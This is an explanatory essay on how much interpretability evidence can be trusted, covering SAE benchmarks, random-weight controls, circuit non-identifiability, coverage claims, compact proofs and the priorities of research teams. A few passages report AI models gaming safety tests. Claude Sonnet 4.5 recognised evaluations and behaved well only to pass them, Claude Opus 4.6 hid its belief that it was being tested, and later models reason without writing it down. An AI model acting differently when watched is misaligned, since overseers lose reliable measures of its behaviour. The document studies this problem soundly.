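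Some SAE researchers have similar doubts about the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite, which Chanin helped write. When two of its tests removed 500 features, scores fell as dictionaries trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. Chanin also ran the single-feature probing test five times on one dictionary and calculated that two scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. That is slightly more than the 0.03 gap between the trained dictionary and the best frozen one. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered the threshold to 0.004, so researchers can fix some of these problems by testing on more datasets.

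### Networks with random weights

Researchers can also replace a model's learned weights with random ones and apply the same method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether they fit the marked tokens. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Explained variance was often similar too.

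The descriptions of the random copies' features needn't be wrong. In a random network whose embeddings stay fixed, the word "file" starts from the same vector every time, and the random layers pass on a transformed version of it. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same strengths $z$. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "file", and "the word file" will be an accurate description of when it fires. The mistake would be to conclude that the model had learned to detect the word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell to about chance.

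They found a difference that the average scores didn't show. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random copies fired on only one or a few tokens at every layer. Bricken and colleagues reported something similar in 2023 for a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for the others.

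SAE researchers raised this point when the result first circulated in early 2025. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one of them argued that single-token features raise the average because they are the easiest to describe. Another was ready to bet that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse" than those from trained ones. Both could be right, but in defending SAEs this way they concede that the average score can't be used to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The first version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title puts the emphasis on the metrics.

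### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some tests came out positive by chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 12 of 240 such tests would come out positive even if there were no real effect.

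*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers face a similar problem, and that they should test a finding against an explicit alternative. The simplest alternative is that a network with the same architecture and random weights would give the same result. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the real model to get a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, then on $B$ random copies to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

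$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator is one more than the number of random copies that did at least as well. With 20 copies, the result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the real model beats them all, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy does as well, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing would, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still carry the information, since much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing with random copies rather than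 with guessing discounts that information, so it measures what training added.

Researchers have to choose a control that suits the claim. To test whether Pythia-160M computes where places are, researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers accounted for significantly more of the variation than the random ones. This supports the claim that the trained layers contribute something, but most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

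### When two explanations fit equally well

Even when a finding beats every random copy, another explanation may fit the evidence equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The smallest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a model whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if either is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every component outside it to zero.

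| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are both perfectly faithful, and neither contains anything unnecessary. They are also the same size, so simplicity can't decide between them. The interventions in the last two columns rule out both, because only the circuit with both components responds to them as the model does. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reveal the missing component. In this example the researcher knows which components to force, but in a large model the second pathway may be one that nobody has thought of, or it may operate only on some prompts.

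The same thing can happen with labels. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first neuron computes the sum of the inputs, and the second computes the sum minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The output is three times the first neuron's value minus four times the second's.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
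|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A researcher could call the first neuron "at least one input is 1" by treating any value above 0.5 as on, and the second "both inputs are 1" by treating any value above 1 as on. But with cut-offs of 1.5 and 0.25, the two labels swap places. Both pairs of labels fit every activation, and under both, the network outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both. An intervention can distinguish the two pairs. If the researcher gives the network two zeros but sets the first neuron to 2, the output is 6, which counts as on. Only the first pair of labels predicts this.

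More than one explanation of a network can pass intervention tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, each of which could be labeled consistently in about 536 ways on average. They also chose two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

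Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several functions together reduced the number, up to four functions. These networks have only two inputs, each 0 or 1, so an explanation only has to be correct in four cases, and the counts may not carry over to language models. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

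Researchers who want only to predict or control the model's output can use any explanation that lets them do so, but those who claim that the model uses a particular algorithm need evidence against the other explanations that fit. If they have none, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, for example that A or B is enough, instead of picking one.

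### Important features that don't recur

A seed sets the random numbers from which SAE training starts. If a feature belongs to the model, another run with a different seed should find it again. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

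The cause is the single direction that holds most of the variance in many models. An SAE can rebuild an activation of (10, 0) with one feature along (1, 0), or with two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each at strength 5, whose second numbers cancel. Another run might use (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the (1, 1) feature from the first pair leaves (5, −5). The −5 was not in the original activation and does damage of its own, so the feature looks important even though the choice of pair was arbitrary. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models.

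Agreement between runs needs a control as well, because even random dictionaries contain some similar directions by chance. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured agreement against that baseline in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when dictionaries from different seeds agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to 2.44 times the random level. Stopping training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore have produced a largely arbitrary dictionary.

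### Six controls and what they cost

Each control catches a different mistake, so researchers should choose controls according to what they want to claim.

| Control | False claim it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same analysis on a model with random weights | The model learned this (when the pattern was already in the words) | A quick refit for each copy of a probe, or a new training run for a dictionary |
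| A dictionary with random parts | A high score shows that the dictionary found the model's features | Three more training runs, at about 12 hours each on one GPU in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments |
| A random set of the same size and type | These components matter specially (when removing any such set does damage) | More ablation runs |
| Held-out text of another kind | The component has this role in general (when it has it in one corpus) | Finding suitable text and repeating the test |
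| Repeated seeds | This feature is a unit of the model (when it is a product of one training run) | One more training run per seed |
| Predictions written down before the intervention | The experiment confirmed the label (when the researcher adjusted the label or the settings afterwards) | Time, and the duty to report failures |

Some random-weight controls require no retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several that take at most one run of the model, such as randomising a single block, randomly rotating the activations or shuffling a probe's target labels. A random network can't serve as a control for loss recovered, though, because it predicts text badly with or without the dictionary.

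Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen dictionaries on the same data and with the same settings as the real one, using several seeds where possible, and comparing the scores test by test. If a dictionary clearly beats its frozen versions at probing but not at editing, its probing score is some evidence of learned features and its editing score isn't. Repeated seeds are also useful for comparing methods. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and on several tests a different variant came first for each seed.

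The new text used to test a label should be of a different kind, since another sample from the same corpus would probably share its quirks. One BERT neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs, but that label would have failed on Wikipedia articles. A label that fails this way can still be useful, but the researcher has to restrict it to the kind of text on which it held.

A written prediction should include the components, the size of the change, the layers, the expected effect, something that should stay the same, and a result that would count against the label. Leaving the settings open makes it more likely that one of them will produce the expected effect by luck. If each of ten independent settings has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. Lindsey and colleagues took this risk in the Dallas example when they searched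 for the range of layers with the largest effect. Researchers who need to search like this can run the same search on a random group of features and compare the best results from the two searches.

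## Wording a coverage claim and the cost of overstating it

A result can pass every control and still mislead people once someone shortens it to a sentence. "We understand 90 percent of the neurons" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check the figure or compare it with another. A complete claim gives:

- what the researchers counted, such as neuron poles, variance or matching answers;
- the total they divided by, and anything they excluded from it;
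- the model and the inputs;
- the ablation and the baseline, if they replaced part of the model;
- the threshold at which something counted as explained;
- what remains unexplained.

Some claims don't need every part, since counting labelled neurons, for example, involves no ablation. A claim that relies on description scores also needs the items on van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist.

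### Three short claims written out in full

"90% of neurons are understood" is a short form of Cammarata's estimate. The full version would be something like this:

> In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main role, often with minor related ones, judging by activations above a chosen cut-off. About 7 percent had two related roles, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

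In the longer version, the claim is that most poles have one main job, which is weaker than claiming that anyone understands them. A reader would also want to know how many poles the audits covered and which texts they used. testingthewaters asked Goodfire for the texts.

"The circuit explains 96% of the behaviour" could describe the circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small, as Zhang and colleagues measured it:

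On sentences built from templates, a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads recovered 95.6 percent of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one, when researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages. An empty circuit scores 0 on this scale. When they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, the score was 64.4 percent. With averages, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right and 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong.

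Even this version should add that the circuit gives no role to the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task without them.

"The dictionary captures 70% of the activations" could come from Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data:

Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance in activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. One type recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent.

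The short claim is true of all four dictionaries, though one of them found about five times as many features as the others. Nobody has the full list of features for a real language model, so researchers should report the layer, the dictionary's width, the number of features active per token, and how much the loss rises when the dictionary replaces the layer. They should also state whether the variance includes the few enormous activations that can dominate it.

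### How claims become too broad

Researchers often measure a proxy and then describe the result as if they had measured the role itself. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, describes a test of this kind from Cammarata's essay. AI agents used the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76 percent of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 percent of the texts meant not to. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict when neurons fire, especially since the two sets of texts were similar. But it doesn't show what the neurons do to the model's output. For example, a description of the "John" neuron could pass this test by accurately stating when the neuron fires,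 without mentioning John.

A result from one model can also be overstated as a claim about AI in general. Cammarata's audits covered open models, but the leading commercial models have unpublished architectures, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders don't know whether the same techniques work on them, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

Claims about ordinary text are especially risky to apply to rare or hostile inputs. Suppose an explanation holds on 99 percent of prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 is an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. The explanation could fail on every such attempt and lower the overall figure by only 0.01 percentage points. testingthewaters lists kinds of text where Goodfire's results might not hold: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and malicious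 requests. The same post suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than it sounds. If $p$ is the probability beforehand that the feature exists, and $d$ is the chance that the search would find it if it did, then the probability that it exists after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

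Claude could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. If a feature for deceiving users had a 10 percent chance of existing, and a search had a 60 percent chance of finding it if it did, an unsuccessful search would lower the chance that it exists only to 4.3 percent. With a search that finds 99 percent of such features, it would fall to about 0.1 percent. Researchers can estimate a search's detection rate by searching for things they know the model represents, and should report that rate alongside a negative result. Even if a reliable search finds no dedicated feature, a combination of other features could represent the same thing.

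Case studies raise a similar problem when researchers publish only the ones that worked. Ten convincing attribution graphs could come from ten attempts or from a hundred. Lindsey and colleagues addressed this by estimating that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Results on a benchmark with tasks fixed in advance are better evidence of how well a method works in general. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented case studies of a tool that translates activations into text. It also reported a benchmark test in which AI agents had to investigate a model that its trainers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

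### How the press reported the 90 percent figure

Cammarata called the October 2026 essay informal and a "working hypothesis". A long note beside the 90 percent estimate contains the caveats about cut-offs, definitions and small samples, and describes any single score as a "broad pointer".

The headline of DeepTech深科技's article the next day was, in translation, "Is AI about to crack the AI black box? Former OpenAI researcher finds that 90% of neurons' functions can be explained". The headline doesn't mention Qwen3-32B, the poles or the preliminary status of the audits. The article itself is much more careful, warning readers not to compare the 90 percent directly with the 1.7 percent from 2023 and adding that understanding single neurons is still far from reconstructing how a whole model computes.

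Another Chinese headline, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), goes further, claiming that AI "is not a black box" and that 99 percent of neurons are clearly visible. The essay's summary, however, gives 99 to 100 percent as the figure for the last layer of one improved image model.

The optimism in the press coverage was already in Cammarata's title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and in the subtitle, which includes the claim that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". Readers who stop there will miss the caveats, so a researcher who wants them to reach readers should put the most important ones in the title or first sentence. For example, "Most neurons in one open model seem to have one main job" is short enough for a headline.

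Sceptical figures need the same care. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because researchers could know the main job of most neurons and still be able to explain almost none of the computation those neurons carry out together. Comparing the two figures would require knowing what Hilton was counting and how.

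Companies may also base business decisions partly on such claims. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. During the talks, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Why the wording matters for safety decisions

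AI companies already use findings about a model's internals when deciding whether it is safe to release. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The tool is trained to describe an activation well enough for a second model to reconstruct it. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

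Evidence from audits can become part of a larger argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour across contexts. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. If an alignment assessment treated "we found no sign of deception" as "there is no deception", the error would carry over into the overall judgement of risk.

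Overstated coverage can also lead a company to relax its other safeguards. Suppose managers believe an internal monitor catches 99 percent of harmful actions when it catches only 80 percent. Twenty times as many harmful actions will get past it as they expect. If they had known the real figure, they might have kept a slower human review.

Test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a clean result can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The original 0 percent therefore measured how the model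 behaved when it could tell it was being tested. The 8 percent isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use either, because the intervention only partly removed that awareness.

### Average scores and guaranteed bounds

Coverage figures describe how well an explanation works on average on the inputs the researchers tried. For some safety decisions, people would prefer a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether an explanation of a model could help prove a minimum level of accuracy.

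A standard ablation test sets the unexplained parts of a model to ordinary values, but a proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so it uses the most harmful values. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". If the model still gives the right answer with those values, the unexplained parts can't make that answer wrong.

The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The explanation is simply that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

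Running the model on every input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it takes a lot of computation. A proof that needs less computation uses the model's structure to replace each input with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers. If a model of this type is right on all the simpler inputs related to the original, it must be right on the original too. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. "Sub-cubic" proofs need even less computation because they rely on the full explanation, for example by treating many of the smaller numbers as one worst case.

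| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than trying every input, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by fewer than 5 percentage points. Cutting the operations by a further factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points. Some proofs that needed little computation guaranteed almost nothing. Two versions gave an accuracy bound of about 0.0003 percent for models that were almost always right.

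The guarantee becomes weak because small unexplained effects add up in the worst case. Suppose the right answer's score leads by 5, and ten parts of the model each add an error of 1 or −1 to that score. If the signs are random, the total error will typically be about 3, and the model will usually be right. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10, so it can't guarantee the answer. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

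A proof can therefore expose gaps that an ablation score misses. In these models, the order of the numbers slightly affects attention. Removing this effect changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent, so an ablation test would suggest that it doesn't matter. A proof still has to put a limit on its size. Across models, the guarantees tended to be tighter where the simplified account of attention fitted better, even for proofs of the same length. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

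Even these guarantees are about averages, because the proofs treat all inputs as equally likely. A guarantee of 95.31 percent allows up to 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and someone attacking the model could choose only the inputs that produce them. The proofs also need a formal definition of a right answer, which is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers" but very hard for "doesn't deceive the user".

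Nobody could use the brute-force method on a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{20}$ prompts of just four tokens. Gross and colleagues leave MLP blocks, normalisation and more complex tasks to future work. They suggest that researchers may have to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what unexplained parts typically do, which would be easier to obtain but would not be guarantees.

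### How much understanding researchers aim for

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. It would instead work on "proxy tasks", measurable problems whose solution should also help with future models, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

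Near-complete understanding still seemed far off to the team because dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes the effects of interventions hard to interpret, and models increasingly work through long sequences of reasoning and tool use. The researchers also regretted spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders while judging progress by reconstruction error. They could reduce the error, but didn't know how low it had to be or what a given reduction would let them do. They learned more from practical tests, such as one of their prediction that classifiers built on a few learned features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

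Claims based on a task still need careful wording, because success on the task is also a proxy. The team warns that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. But readers can at least learn from a task result what someone managed to do with the explanation.

Some researchers objected to the change. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that demanding a clear route to impact steers people away from deep scientific discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. The team accepts that some researchers should pursue basic science, and doesn't rule out that the more ambitious programme could succeed with time.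 But it argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. The team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gave more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more.

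The need for internal monitoring is therefore growing before the tools are ready. 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the update, explains that large networks have proved extremely difficult to reverse-engineer completely. It also reports Anthropic's view that its internal monitoring can catch problems other methods miss but isn't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the field was on the right track towards something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

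Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has argued that partial understanding is useful. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. But Wiblin summarised Nanda's argument as saying that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should still help if people combine it with other methods.

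Whether that is enough depends on the use. Taken literally, detecting 90 percent of concepts 90 percent of the time means an 81 percent chance of detecting a given concept. Suppose a harmful plan involves four concepts and the tool misses each one independently. It would have a 99.9 percent chance of detecting at least one, which would be excellent for raising an alarm, but only a 43 percent chance of detecting all four, so it would be poor at showing what the plan was. It would also be a poor alarm if it consistently missed the concepts that harmful plans tend to use.

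Cammarata believes a much fuller understanding is now possible. If a network's own neurons are the right units, researchers can study them directly instead of first training a dictionary that leaves an error. The improved InceptionV1 is the first substantial network that Cammarata feels able to call mostly understood. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than for mixtures of unrelated things. AI agents can also do much more of the work than people could. DeepTech深科技 reports that the agents examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs, and that Cammarata expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain.

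According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. The results so far are stronger for individual neurons than for how they work together. To support the larger claim, researchers would need to use their explanations to predict a language model's behaviour on prompts they hadn't studied, including those the model gets wrong.
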